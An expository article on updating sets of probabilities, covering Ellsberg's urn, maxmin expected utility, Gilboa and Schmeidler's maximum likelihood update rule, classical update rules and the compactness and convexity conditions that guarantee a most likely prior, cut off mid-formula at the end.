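# Maximum likelihood updating of sets of probabilities: Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, classical update rules and their limits

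## Sets of probabilities and the problem of updating them

Maximum likelihood updating is a rule for revising beliefs after learning that an event has occurred, when those beliefs are represented by a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The person keeps only the distributions that gave the event the highest probability and updates each by Bayes' rule. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the rule in 1993, for use with a theory of choice under unknown odds that they had published in 1989. Other rules keep more of the set, or all of it, and economists, statisticians and philosophers disagree about which one a reasonable person should follow.

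### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, supplied the standard example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are blue or green, and the bettor has no information about the split. (Ellsberg used red, black and yellow.) Someone will draw one ball at random.

Decision theorists describe such a situation by its states, the mutually exclusive ways things could turn out, which here are red, blue and green. An event is a set of states, so "the ball is not green" is the event that contains red and blue. A prior is a probability distribution over the states that a person holds before learning more. The contents of the urn fix the probability of red at 1/3. If b is the probability of blue, then green has probability 2/3 − b, and b can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. With 60 blue and green balls in total, b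 could take only 61 values, but the usual treatment also allows the values in between, since a person unsure between two compositions might settle on an average of them.

The set of priors, C, therefore contains every distribution of the form (1/3, b, 2/3 − b). Philosophers also call such a set a credal set. An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any prior in C gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

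| Event | Probability under the prior with blue = b | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| blue | b | 0 | 2/3 |
| green | 2/3 − b | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or blue | 1/3 + b | 1/3 | 1 |
| red or green | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
| blue or green | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The upper probability of an event always equals 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. Blue has an upper probability of 2/3 because "red or green" has a lower probability of 1/3. Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. Blue and green each have a lower probability of 0, but "blue or green" has a lower probability of 2/3. The ranges also carry less information than the set. Someone who knew only that blue and green each lie between 0 and 2/3 could not tell that a high value for one forces a low value for the other. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia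 of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the set itself represents the belief and the ranges only summarise it.

### Acts and the maxmin rule

An act is an option, described by the consequence it yields in each state. Ellsberg considered four acts, each a bet that pays $100 if won and nothing otherwise. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know.

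No single prior can explain this pair of choices if the bettor maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities. Let r, b and g be the probabilities of red, blue and green. Preferring red to blue requires r > b, but preferring "blue or green" to "red or green" requires b + g > r + g, and hence b > r. Each bet in the second pair is a bet from the first pair with the same extra prize on green, so a bettor who maximises expected utility must rank both pairs the same way. The statistician Leonard Savage had made this a principle of rational choice. The pattern recurs in many experiments, though some later ones found it less often than expected. Al-Najjar and Weinstein have argued that it arises because bettors are suspicious and act as if whoever offers the bet could rig the odds against them.

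Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, offered an explanation that treats the choices as consistent. The bettor, in their account, has "too little information to form a prior", regards a whole set of priors as possible, and judges each act by its lowest expected utility over that set. In symbols, the value of an act f is

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

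where the sum runs over the states s and u gives the utility of a consequence. Economists call this maxmin expected utility, because the bettor picks the act whose minimum is greatest. Setting the utility of $100 at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0 gives these values for the urn:

| Bet | Expected utility under the prior with blue = b | Lowest value | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | every b |
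| blue | b | 0 | b = 0 |
| red or green | 1 − b | 1/3 | b = 2/3 |
| blue or green | 2/3 | 2/3 | every b |

Red beats blue by 1/3 to 0, and "blue or green" beats "red or green" by 2/3 to 1/3, as in Ellsberg's pattern. The contradiction disappears because the bettor evaluates different acts at different priors. A bet on blue does worst if the urn contains no blue balls, and a bet on "red or green" does worst if it contains no green ones. Ellsberg gave a milder account, in which people lean towards the worst case "without actually expecting the worst", as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest.

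Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from conditions on a person's preferences, two of which largely determine its form. Standard expected utility theory includes an independence axiom: if someone prefers f to g, then mixing both with a further act h, using the same lottery each time, leaves the preference unchanged. The urn shows why a cautious bettor might reject this axiom. A bet on blue and a bet on green both have value 0, so the bettor is indifferent between them. If a fair coin decides which of the two the bettor receives, the combined bet wins half the time whenever the ball is not red, so its expected utility is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 under every prior. Mixing the bet on green with itself leaves its value at 0. The bettor therefore strictly prefers the mixture of blue and green, because the coin acts as a hedge.

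Gilboa and Schmeidler accordingly kept the independence axiom only for mixtures with a constant act, which yields the same thing in every state and so cannot serve as a hedge. They added uncertainty aversion, the condition that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. In a 1989 paper they proved that preferences satisfy these two conditions, along with requirements of order, continuity and monotonicity, exactly when the maxmin formula represents them for some utility function and some closed and convex set of priors (a set that includes its boundary and every average of its members). The set is unique unless the person is indifferent among all acts. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, acts yield lotteries over prizes. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren later found axioms for the same rule where acts yield plain consequences.

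### Reasons for using sets

Besides unknown odds in a gamble, scarce evidence is a reason to represent belief by a set of probabilities, and philosophers usually put it first. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of the chance of snow in London on a New Year's Day some years away. A person may be confident that snow is unlikely, but far likelier than on Midsummer's Day, and still have no reason to choose 0.35 over 0.34. The philosopher James Joyce argues that beliefs should be no sharper than the evidence requires, so an exact figure here would be irrational. Others hold only that imprecision is permissible. Isaac Levi, another philosopher, thought that even a person with perfect insight into her own mind might decline to name a number because any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

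If one coin is known to be fair and another could have any bias, a single prior will probably give heads a probability of 1/2 for both, which hides the difference in what the person knows. A set of probabilities gives heads exactly 1/2 for the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the other. Defenders of single priors answer that the difference shows up in how the two beliefs respond to new tosses, since a belief based on a hundred observed tosses is hard to move. This is a fair reply about belief, but it does not explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the fair coin now. A theory that made this preference rational because the beliefs respond differently to new tosses would also depart from expected utility.

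Disagreement is a further reason to use sets of probabilities. Suppose one member of a committee gives two propositions probability 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both regard the propositions as independent. Averaging their distributions gives each proposition 1/2 but gives the conjunction 5/18, not the 1/4 that independence requires. The average therefore loses the independence on which both members agreed, while a set containing both distributions preserves it. Levi thought that a single person could be in conflict in the same way, and some philosophers picture a credal set as a committee inside one head.

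These arguments don't establish a rule for choosing, and many authors who accept sets of priors do not accept the maxmin rule. One alternative ranks an act above another only when every prior in the set gives it the higher expected utility. In Ellsberg's urn this leaves red and blue unranked, since b may lie on either side of 1/3. This differs from indifference, because adding one dollar to the prize on blue would break a tie but would still leave the two bets unranked. Maxmin always gives a ranking, but it can lead to bad choices in sequences of bets. Suppose a person knows nothing about a coin and is offered a bet that loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, followed by one that wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If she judges each bet separately by its worst case, she refuses both, although accepting both would guarantee a gain of 5. Adam Elga used such a case to argue against imprecise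 belief altogether. Critics have replied that some decision rules for sets do forbid refusing both bets, and that a fault in a decision rule would not be a fault in the beliefs. All these authors face the question of how to update a set, whatever they think about choice.

### From one prior to many

With a single prior the standard answer is Bayes' rule, or conditioning. On learning an event E, a person with prior p replaces p(X), the probability of any event X, by

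p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E).

The probabilities of states outside E drop to zero, and those of states inside E rise proportionally until they sum to 1. Suppose the bettor has a single prior that gives each colour 1/3, and someone looks at the ball and truthfully reports that it is not green. "Not green" has prior probability 2/3, so the probability of red rises from 1/3 to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2.

Of the several arguments for this rule, Hanany and Klibanoff regard dynamic consistency as the main one. Dynamic consistency means that the choices a person makes after learning E should carry out the plan she preferred beforehand. An expected utility maximiser who updates by conditioning meets this requirement. If two acts have the same consequences whenever E fails, the difference between their expected utilities under p equals p(E) times the difference under the conditional distribution. So as long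 as p(E) is above zero, whichever act was better beforehand is still better once E has happened.

*Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grove and Halpern, 1998) discusses a different argument, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who imposed only two requirements. The new distribution must give the evidence E probability 1, and the result must not depend on how finely one describes the states, so that splitting "blue" into "blue on a rainy day" and "blue on a dry day" does not change the probabilities of the colours. Conditioning is the only rule for turning one distribution into another that meets both requirements. For sets, Grove and Halpern found that several rules meet them, including conditioning every prior, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, and a rule that discards the old set and adopts every distribution that gives E probability 1.

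In the urn example, each prior in C yields its own conditional distribution after the report that the ball is not green. Each prior also assigned the report its own probability beforehand, 1/3 + b, which statisticians call the prior's likelihood.

| Prior | Likelihood of "not green" | Red after conditioning | Blue after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 (no blue balls) | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| b = 1/3 (30 blue, 30 green) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
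| b = 2/3 (no green balls) | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The report was certain to be true if the urn held no green balls, and had one chance in three if all 60 were green, so it is some evidence about the urn as well as the ball. Someone who began with equal confidence in those two compositions would, by Bayes' rule, end with 3/4 on the urn without green balls and 1/4 on the other. A single prior that averages the two makes this adjustment when the person conditions it. A set of priors without weights has nothing to adjust in this way. If the person conditions every prior and keeps them all, b = 0 has the same standing after the report as before it, even though the report was three times as likely under b = 2/3.

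But a factor of three is weak evidence, and one draw does not rule out an urn without blue balls. Someone who adopted a set because she knew too little to weigh its members might well object to discarding some of them on so little evidence. Whether discarding them is justified also depends on what the members represent. Gilboa and Schmeidler allowed C to be either a generalised state of belief or a list of the possible true distributions in a statistical problem. In the second case, the maxmin rule becomes Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, and a low likelihood counts against a candidate for the truth, as in any statistical test. It is less clear what a low likelihood counts against if the members merely mark the limits of someone's indecision.

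Which priors the bettor keeps affects what she does next. Suppose that after the report she can bet on red or on blue, and that she still uses the maxmin rule. If she has kept every prior, red is worth at least 1/3 and blue may be worth nothing, so she bets on red. If she has kept only b = 2/3, red is worth 1/3 and blue is worth 2/3, so she bets on blue.

In *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, Cheng (2021) describes updating a set of priors in up to two steps. The person may first use the event to discard priors that now seem implausible, and then applies Bayes' rule to the rest. Most philosophers who work with sets of probabilities discard only the priors that gave the event probability zero, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule keeps only those that gave it the highest probability. Cheng treats these policies as opposite extremes. They differ on how much a single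 event should count against a prior that made it improbable.

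## The maximum likelihood rule and the class of classical update rules

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule discards a prior as soon as any other prior in C gave the event a higher probability. A person who learns E first selects the priors with the highest likelihood:

C*(E) = {p in C : p(E) ≥ q(E) for every q in C}.

She then conditions each selected prior on E. The updated set is

{p(· | E) : p in C*(E)},

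where p(· | E) stands for the distribution that results from conditioning p on E.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, describes the rule in the same way, and Cheng uses the same notation for the selected set. Grove and Halpern state the rule for any set of priors, closed and convex or not, and require each selected prior to give E a probability above zero. If every prior gives E probability zero, they all tie, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so Grove and Halpern's version returns an empty set. The definition also requires some prior in C to attain the highest likelihood, which Gilboa and Schmeidler ensured by assuming that C is closed and convex.

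All the priors in C*(E) gave E the same probability, which we can call m. Conditioning therefore divides each of them by the same number: the updated probability of an event X is p(X and E)/m. A person who conditions every prior in C divides by p(E), which may differ from one prior to the next. If she uses the maxmin rule, the value of an act f after she learns E is

V(f | E) = min over p in C*(E) of (1/m) · Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

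where the sum runs over the states in E only. For full Bayesian updating, Cheng has the same formula with C in place of C*(E) and p(E) in place of m. A minimum over part of a set is never lower than the minimum over the whole of it, so someone who follows the maximum likelihood rule values every act at least as highly as someone who starts with the same priors and keeps them all.

### The urn after two reports

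In Ellsberg's urn, where b is the probability of blue, the report that the ball is not green is most likely when b = 2/3. C*(E) therefore contains only the prior (1/3, 2/3, 0), which describes an urn without green balls. This prior already assigns the report probability 1, so conditioning does not change it.

Full Bayesian updating keeps every value of b, and the probability of red becomes 1/(1 + 3b). The table compares the results. A unit bet yields utility 1 if won and 0 if lost.

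| After "not green" | Maximum likelihood rule | Full Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|
| Priors kept | b = 2/3 | every b from 0 to 2/3 |
| Probability of red | 1/3 | from 1/3 to 1 |
| Probability of blue | 2/3 | from 0 to 2/3 |
| Value of a unit bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Value of a unit bet on blue | 2/3 | 0 |

A bettor who follows the maximum likelihood rule now has one prior left and behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Since the ball must be red or blue, her values for the two bets add up to 1. A bettor who has kept every prior judges each bet by a different composition of the urn, so her values add up to only 1/3.

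The two bettors still agree about many acts. An act that yields utility x if the ball is red and y if it is blue is worth (x + 2y)/3 under the maximum likelihood rule. Full Bayesian updating gives the same value when x is at least as large as y, because the act then does worst in the urn with the most blue balls, which both bettors have kept. If y is larger than x, the act does worst in the urn without blue balls, and its value under full Bayesian updating is only x. The two rules therefore value an act differently only when its worst case is a prior that the maximum likelihood rule discards.

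The same disagreement arises with a much narrower set than C, which contains an urn with no green balls. Suppose the bettor is sure that between 21 and 39 of the balls are blue. After the report "not green", the maximum likelihood rule keeps only the urn with 39 blue balls, in which 69 balls are not green. Red then has probability 30/69, about 0.43, and blue 39/69, about 0.57, so she bets on blue. If she had kept every prior, red would still be worth 0.43, but blue would be worth only 21/51, about 0.41, and she would bet on red. The two rules lead to different bets for any range centred on 30 blue balls, however narrow, though the difference in value between the bets shrinks with the range.

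Now suppose the report is that the ball is not red. Every prior gave this report a probability of 2/3, because the number of red balls is known. C*(E) is therefore the whole of C, and the maximum likelihood rule discards no priors, which is reasonable because the report is no evidence about how the other 60 balls divide between blue and green. The probability of blue becomes b/(2/3), or 3b/2, which ranges from 0 to 1. Both rules give this range, and under both a unit bet on blue is worth 0, as is a unit bet on green.

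The two rules agree in the same way after any event whose upper and lower probabilities coincide. They can also agree when the maximum likelihood rule discards many priors. Suppose someone also tosses a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and any chance in that range could go with any composition of the urn. After heads, the maximum likelihood rule keeps only the priors that put the chance at 0.6. Those priors still include every composition of the urn, so beliefs about the ball are the same as under full Bayesian updating.

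### The rule's origin in statistics

Maximum likelihood was a method of estimation in statistics long before it became a rule for updating beliefs. A statistician who uses it starts with a family of candidate distributions and picks the one under which the observed data were most probable, without assigning probabilities to the candidates themselves. Suppose someone draws nine balls from the urn, returning each one before drawing the next, and gets three red, four blue and two green. For a given b, the probability of that sequence is

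(1/3)³ · b⁴ · (2/3 − b)²,

which is highest at b = 4/9. The statistician's estimate is therefore 40 blue balls and 20 green ones.

A person whose set C contains one prior for each value of b, and who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, also gives blue a probability of 4/9 on the next draw, because she keeps only the prior with b = 4/9. Adding averages of these priors to make C convex would not change the result, because no average can give the observed sequence a higher probability than the prior with b = 4/9 does. Full Bayesian updating would exclude only b = 0 and b = 2/3, which make the sequence impossible, so after nine draws the probability of blue on the next one could still be anything strictly between 0 and 2/3.

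In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, a Northwestern University discussion paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991) described their result as a kind of Bayesian foundation for classical statistics. Savage and others had derived the use of a single prior from axioms about choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted to derive a method of classical inference in the same way, from conditions on a person's preferences before and after she learns an event. They also thought that their approach might suggest new techniques of inference, and that economists needed an update rule before they could use sets of priors in many of their models. The paper gives one account for beliefs represented by sets of priors and another for beliefs represented by capacities, which assign weights to events but need not be additive. The two accounts coincide for people whom both theories describe.

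Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992) presented the work at a conference on reasoning about knowledge in Monterey, California. Most later authors cite the article of the same title in the *Journal of Economic Theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993), so the rule is usually dated to 1993.

Maximum likelihood is one method of classical statistics, and others keep more than the best candidate. A hypothesis test, for instance, rejects only the candidates under which data as extreme as those observed would have been very improbable.

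### Classical update rules

Gilboa and Schmeidler placed the maximum likelihood rule in a wider class, which they called classical update rules. In the form that Grove and Halpern give, a classical update rule picks some subset of C and conditions each prior in that subset on E. In symbols, a function R assigns to every set of priors C and event E a subset R(C, E) of C, and the updated set is

{p(· | E) : p in R(C, E)}.

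As in classical statistics, the evidence selects among candidates but does not give the remaining ones different weights.

Grove and Halpern list four rules of this form. Full Bayesian updating takes R(C, E) to be all the priors that gave E a probability above zero, and the maximum likelihood rule takes it to be C*(E). Constraining keeps only the priors that gave E probability 1. It is usually defined without conditioning, but it belongs to the class because conditioning such a prior on E leaves it unchanged. The fourth rule always returns the empty set, and it qualifies because the empty set is a subset of C.

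Grove and Halpern's list does not include the rule that discards all information except E and replaces C with the set of all distributions that give E probability 1. The urn example shows why.

| Rule | Priors kept | After "not green" | After "not red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian updating | those with p(E) above 0 | red from 1/3 to 1 | blue from 0 to 1 |
| Maximum likelihood rule | those with the highest p(E) | red 1/3 | blue from 0 to 1 |
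| Constraining | those with p(E) = 1 | red 1/3 | empty set |
| Returning nothing | none | empty set | empty set |
| Forgetting everything except E (not classical) | none; starts afresh | red from 0 to 1 | blue from 0 to 1 |

After "not green", the forgetful rule allows a distribution in which the ball is certainly blue. Every prior in C gives red a probability of 1/3, and conditioning on "not green" cannot lower it, so conditioning any subset of C cannot produce that distribution. After "not red", the forgetful rule gives the same set as full Bayesian updating, but only because C already allows every division of the blue and green balls. A classical rule must have the required form for every set and every event, so the failure on "not green" is enough to exclude the forgetful rule.

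The table also shows that constraining and the maximum likelihood rule agree on "not green", because the urn without green balls gives that report probability 1. For the bettor who is sure that between 21 and 39 balls are blue, no prior gives the report probability 1, so constraining returns the empty set, while the maximum likelihood rule keeps the urn with 39 blue balls.

Grove and Halpern define two further rules that fall outside the class. The first conditions each prior on E and also on every more specific event that the person might have learned along with E. Suppose the only prior gives each colour probability 1/3 and the person learns "not green". The rule returns an even split between red and blue, certainty of red, and certainty of blue, whereas a classical rule can return only the even split or nothing. The second rule adds to C any distribution that its members approach without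 reaching, then conditions the enlarged set. If C contained the priors for every b below 2/3 but not the prior for 2/3 itself, this rule would still return the distribution with red at 1/3 and blue at 2/3, which does not come from any prior in C. When C is closed, there is nothing to add, and the rule coincides with full Bayesian updating.

Under a classical rule, every belief in the updated set must come from a prior in C by Bayes' rule. For a person with a single prior, this leaves only ordinary conditioning or an empty set. For a person with many priors, the definition does not determine which of them to keep, and the choice may depend on C and E in any way. A rule that kept the priors with the *lowest* likelihood would qualify. A person following it would keep only the urn without blue balls after "not green" and conclude that the ball was certainly red. A rule that used full Bayesian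 updating after "not green" and the maximum likelihood rule after "not blue" would also qualify, even with no reason for treating the two reports differently. Showing that a rule is classical is therefore not enough to justify following it.

Pires mentions two conditions that Gilboa and Schmeidler imposed on rules for updating preferences. First, learning only that one of the possible states has occurred should leave a person's preferences unchanged. Second, once she has learned E, her preferences should depend only on what acts yield in the states of E. Classical rules meet the second condition as long as they keep at least one prior, since the updated distributions give E probability 1. The first condition excludes the rule that always returns the empty set, which would leave a person without beliefs after an uninformative report. The maximum likelihood rule meets the first condition because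 every prior gives the whole set of states probability 1, so all of them tie and are kept. The rule that keeps the priors with the lowest likelihood meets it for the same reason, so the two conditions cannot justify choosing priors for their high likelihood.

The maximum likelihood rule needs the freedom to let the choice depend on C, because it compares each prior with the others. Suppose C contained only the urn without blue balls and the urn with 30 blue and 30 green. After the report "not green", the rule would keep the second urn, which made the report twice as probable as the first did. If C also contained the urn without green balls, the rule would discard the second urn after the same report. This never happens under full Bayesian updating or constraining, where the treatment of each prior depends on that prior alone. Grove and Halpern include such member-by-member updating among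 the postulates from which they derive conditioning, and the maximum likelihood rule is the only one of their four classical rules that violates it. The dependence on C is natural for an estimate, since the best candidate is the best of those considered. It's harder to defend if C describes a state of mind, because adding one far-fetched prior can then remove all the moderate ones.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, propose rules that condition a subset of C on E, where the choice of subset depends not only on C and E but also on the person's preferences and the choice problem she faces, including the acts available to her. Two bettors with the same set of priors who learn the same event could then keep different priors because they had different options. Grove and Halpern's update functions take only a set and an event as inputs, so their definition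 excludes these rules, although any single update under these rules has the form of a classical one.

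## When a most likely prior exists: closed, compact and convex sets

The likelihoods p(E) of the priors in C always have a supremum, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. The maximum likelihood rule keeps only priors whose likelihood equals the supremum, and C may contain no such prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler assumed that C is closed and convex, and Grove and Halpern remark that this guarantees a most likely prior. Closedness alone is enough, but with infinitely many states the guarantee also depends on how "closed" is defined.

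### Finitely many states

With finitely many states, a prior is a list of probabilities, one for each state, and a sequence of priors converges when the probability of each state converges. A set of priors is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2025) expresses this condition in terms of beliefs: a person who finds every belief in a converging sequence plausible must also find the limit plausible.

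The simplest example with no most likely prior uses a set that Grove and Halpern introduced for another purpose. There are two states, 1 and 2, and C contains every prior that gives state 2 a probability below 1. Suppose the person learns that the state is 2. For every prior in C, another gives state 2 a higher probability, so the maximum likelihood rule returns the empty set. Full Bayesian updating, by contrast, drops only the prior that gives state 2 probability 0 and updates all the others to give it probability 1. C is convex, since an average of two numbers below 1 is also below 1, so convexity does not guarantee a most likely prior.

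In Ellsberg's urn, too, a set of priors may have no most likely member. If a bettor knows that the urn contains at least one green ball, her set is closed, and b, the probability of blue, goes up to 59/90. After the report "not green" she keeps the prior with b = 59/90. If she instead assumes only that green has some positive probability, her set allows every b below 2/3. It has no largest b, so the same report leaves her with no priors.

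When there are finitely many states, a closed set C of priors contains a most likely prior because C is compact. Compactness follows from the Heine–Borel theorem, since all the probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The proof that a most likely prior exists needs only one consequence of compactness, which is that nested non-empty closed subsets of a compact set have a point in common.

Let m be the supremum of the likelihoods, and for each whole number n let C_n contain the priors in C whose likelihood is at least m − 1/n. No C_n is empty, because otherwise m − 1/n would be an upper bound smaller than m. Each C_n is also closed, because the likelihood p(E) is the sum of the probabilities of the states in E and so varies continuously with p. Each C_n contains the next one, so by compactness some prior belongs to all of them. Its likelihood is at least m − 1/n for every n, so it equals m.

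The proof relies on compactness and on the continuity of p(E), meaning that likelihoods converge when priors do. It does not use convexity, because it never averages two priors. It also shows that the set of most likely priors, C*(E), is closed. The same argument applied to expected utilities shows that the minimum in the maxmin rule exists. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) points out that the prior that attains a bound can differ from event to event. In the urn, "not green" has its highest probability at b = 2/3, and "not blue" at b = 0.

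### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states there are several notions of convergence, and whether a set is closed depends on which one is used. Grove and Halpern define the closure of a set using a strict one, convergence in norm. It measures the distance between two priors by the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Under this definition, a closed and convex set may have no most likely prior.

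Let the states be 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each n from 2 upwards, let p_n put probability 1 − 1/n on state n and 1/n on state 0. The person learns that the state is not 0. The likelihoods are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their supremum is 1. Now let C be the norm-closed convex hull of these priors, the smallest convex set that contains them all and is closed in norm. An average that gives p_n the weight w_n assigns state 0 the probability

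w_2/2 + w_3/3 + w_4/4 + …,

which is above zero, because the weights add up to 1. Limits in norm don't change this. The weight w_n is n/(n − 1) times the probability of state n, and that factor is never more than 2. If a sequence of averages converges in norm, the weights therefore converge too, to new weights that still add up to 1. The limit is again an average of the p_n, possibly of infinitely many, and it gives state 0 a positive probability. So no prior in C gives "not 0" a probability of 1, and the maximum likelihood rule returns the empty set. Full Bayesian updating returns every distribution over the states from 2 upwards.

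C is closed here but not compact. For each n, the priors in C with likelihood at least 1 − 1/n form a closed set. These sets are nested, but no prior belongs to all of them, because the probability moves to higher and higher states as n grows.

Gilboa and Schmeidler avoid this by using a different topology, or formal notion of closeness. In the weak* topology, priors converge when the probability of each event converges, though convergence may be much slower for some events than for others. (The full definition uses nets, which generalise sequences.) They also allow priors that are only finitely additive. Under such a prior, the probability of a union of two disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities, but this need not hold for a union of infinitely many. Probability theory usually requires it for infinite sequences of disjoint events as well, a condition called countable additivity.

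With these two choices the set of all priors is compact. Each prior assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every event, and the collection of all such assignments is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. The conditions that single out the finitely additive probabilities, such as p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) for disjoint A and B, each involve finitely many events, so they still hold in the limit. The set of priors is therefore a closed subset of a compact set, and so is compact. The likelihood p(E) is continuous because convergence on every event includes convergence on E. The proof for finitely many states then applies unchanged. Grove and Halpern's remark is therefore correct for Gilboa and Schmeidler's topology, and for any finite number of states. With infinitely many states, it is incorrect for the closure defined in Grove and Halpern's own paper.

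In the example, the weak* closure of C contains priors that give "not 0" a probability of 1. Such a prior gives state 0 no probability. This is possible only if all the weights w_n vanish in the limit, so every other single state has probability 0 too. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) builds a probability of this kind from a free ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a consistent choice of one side from every division of the whole numbers into two sets, and a free one never includes a finite set. The chosen sets get probability 1 and all others get 0, so each number has probability 0 while all of them together have probability 1.

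This repair has serious drawbacks. After learning "not 0", the person is certain that the state is above any given number. She values an act that yields utility 1/n in state n at 0, the same as receiving nothing, although the act does better in every remaining state. If she then learns that the state is 7, she cannot condition any of her priors on this, because they all give state 7 probability zero. Yet C contained a prior, p_7, that gave state 7 probability 6/7.

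Keeping countable additivity requires restricting C further, because the set of all countably additive priors is not compact in the weak* topology. *Finite ergodic components for upper probabilities* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the rational numbers as states. Each prior in a sequence gives one number probability 1, and these numbers approach the square root of 2. Any limit would give each rational number probability zero, so it could not be countably additive, because the total would then be zero instead of 1. Feng and colleagues work with upper probabilities that satisfy a continuity condition, which requires them to fall to zero along any sequence of events that shrinks until no state is left. Every finitely additive prior that never exceeds such an upper probability is countably additive, and the set of all these priors is compact. In the example above the condition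 fails, because the states from N upwards have an upper probability of 1 however large N is. If every prior had to give those states a total probability of at most 10/N, the condition would hold, and a closed set of such priors would have a countably additive most likely prior.

Another way to keep countable additivity is to use a weaker notion of convergence, but this does not help with every event. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, require only that the expectations of continuous functions converge. If the states form a compact space, every closed set of countably additive priors is then compact. But p(E) may no longer be continuous. Suppose state n in the example is the point 1/n on a line, and state 0 is the point 0. The states now form a compact set. The priors p_n converge to certainty of 0, because the points 1/n converge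 to 0, so the limit gives "not 0" a probability of 0. The closed convex hull of the p_n is compact, but none of its priors gives "not 0" a probability of 1. Compactness is useful only if p(E) is continuous in the same topology, or at least never drops in the limit. With this kind of convergence, p(E) never drops when E is a closed set of states, so a most likely prior exists for those events.

### What convexity adds

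If C is convex and a most likely prior exists, the set C*(E) of most likely priors is a face of C. A face of a convex set is a convex part that contains two members of the set whenever it contains an average of them with positive weight on both. The corners, edges and sides of a cube are faces, and so is the whole cube. An average of two most likely priors also has the maximum likelihood m, so C*(E) is convex. If an average of two priors in C, with positive weight on both, has likelihood m, then both priors have likelihood m, because neither can exceed m to compensate for the other.

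An extreme point of a convex set is a member that is not an average of two others, such as a corner of the cube. By the Krein–Milman theorem, a compact convex set is the closed convex hull of its extreme points, at least in the spaces considered here. C*(E) is compact and convex, so it has an extreme point. Because C*(E) is a face of C, that point is also an extreme point of C. At least one of the most likely priors is therefore an extreme point of C.

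This makes the rule easy to compute in many cases. *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions* (2016) explains that C is a polyhedron if there are finitely many states and C consists of all priors that satisfy a finite list of lower bounds on expected values. One then only has to compare the likelihoods at its corners. Cheng uses a triangle of priors on three states. The first corner splits the probability evenly between states 1 and 3, the second splits it evenly between states 2 and 3, and the third gives each state a third. If the person learns that the state is 1 or 2, the likelihoods at the corners are 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3, so she keeps only the third corner and ends with an even split between the two states. If she learns that the state is 3, the likelihoods are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, so she keeps the whole edge between the first two corners. Because the rule compares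 corners, a slight change in C can make a different corner the most likely, and the updated set can then jump.

The updated set is convex too. Conditioning divides every kept prior by the same m, so a weighted average of two conditioned priors equals the same weighted average of the original two, conditioned. Since the updated set is also closed, it can serve as the set of priors for the next update.

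Some theories need a single belief after updating, and convexity prevents ties when choosing it. Suleymanov models a person who has a best guess and a set of plausible priors on finitely many states. After learning E, she adopts the most likely prior whose conditional distribution is closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to that of her best guess. A closed and convex set has exactly one closest member. Suppose she knows the urn holds at least 20 blue and at least 10 green balls, and her best guess is 40 blue and 20 green. After "not red" all her priors are equally likely, and blue may have any probability from 1/3 to 5/6. She picks 2/3, as her best guess implies. After "not green" only the prior with 50 blue balls remains, and blue gets 5/8.

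Convexity also makes the set of priors in the maxmin theorem unique. To prove this, Gilboa and Schmeidler suppose that two different closed and convex sets represent the same preferences. One of them must contain a prior that the other lacks. By a separation theorem, some act has a lower expected utility under this prior than under every prior in the other set. The two sets therefore give the act different values, and some constant act has a value between them, so the two sets rank these two acts differently, which contradicts the supposition. Without convexity, the set would not be unique. In Ellsberg's urn, a set that contains only the two extreme priors, b = 0 and b = 2/3, leads to the same maxmin choices as the full range between them.

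### Taking the convex hull first

A person's preferences therefore do not show whether she considers only two compositions of the urn or also everything in between. As long as the original set is compact, the maximum likelihood rule leads to the same choices in both cases, so it does not depend on a difference that her earlier choices could not reveal.

Let K be a compact set of priors, convex or not, and let co(K) be its convex hull, the set of all averages of finitely many members of K. Let m be the highest likelihood in K. No average exceeds the largest of the numbers that go into it, so m is also the highest likelihood in co(K). Consider a member of co(K),

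p = w_1 p_1 + … + w_k p_k,

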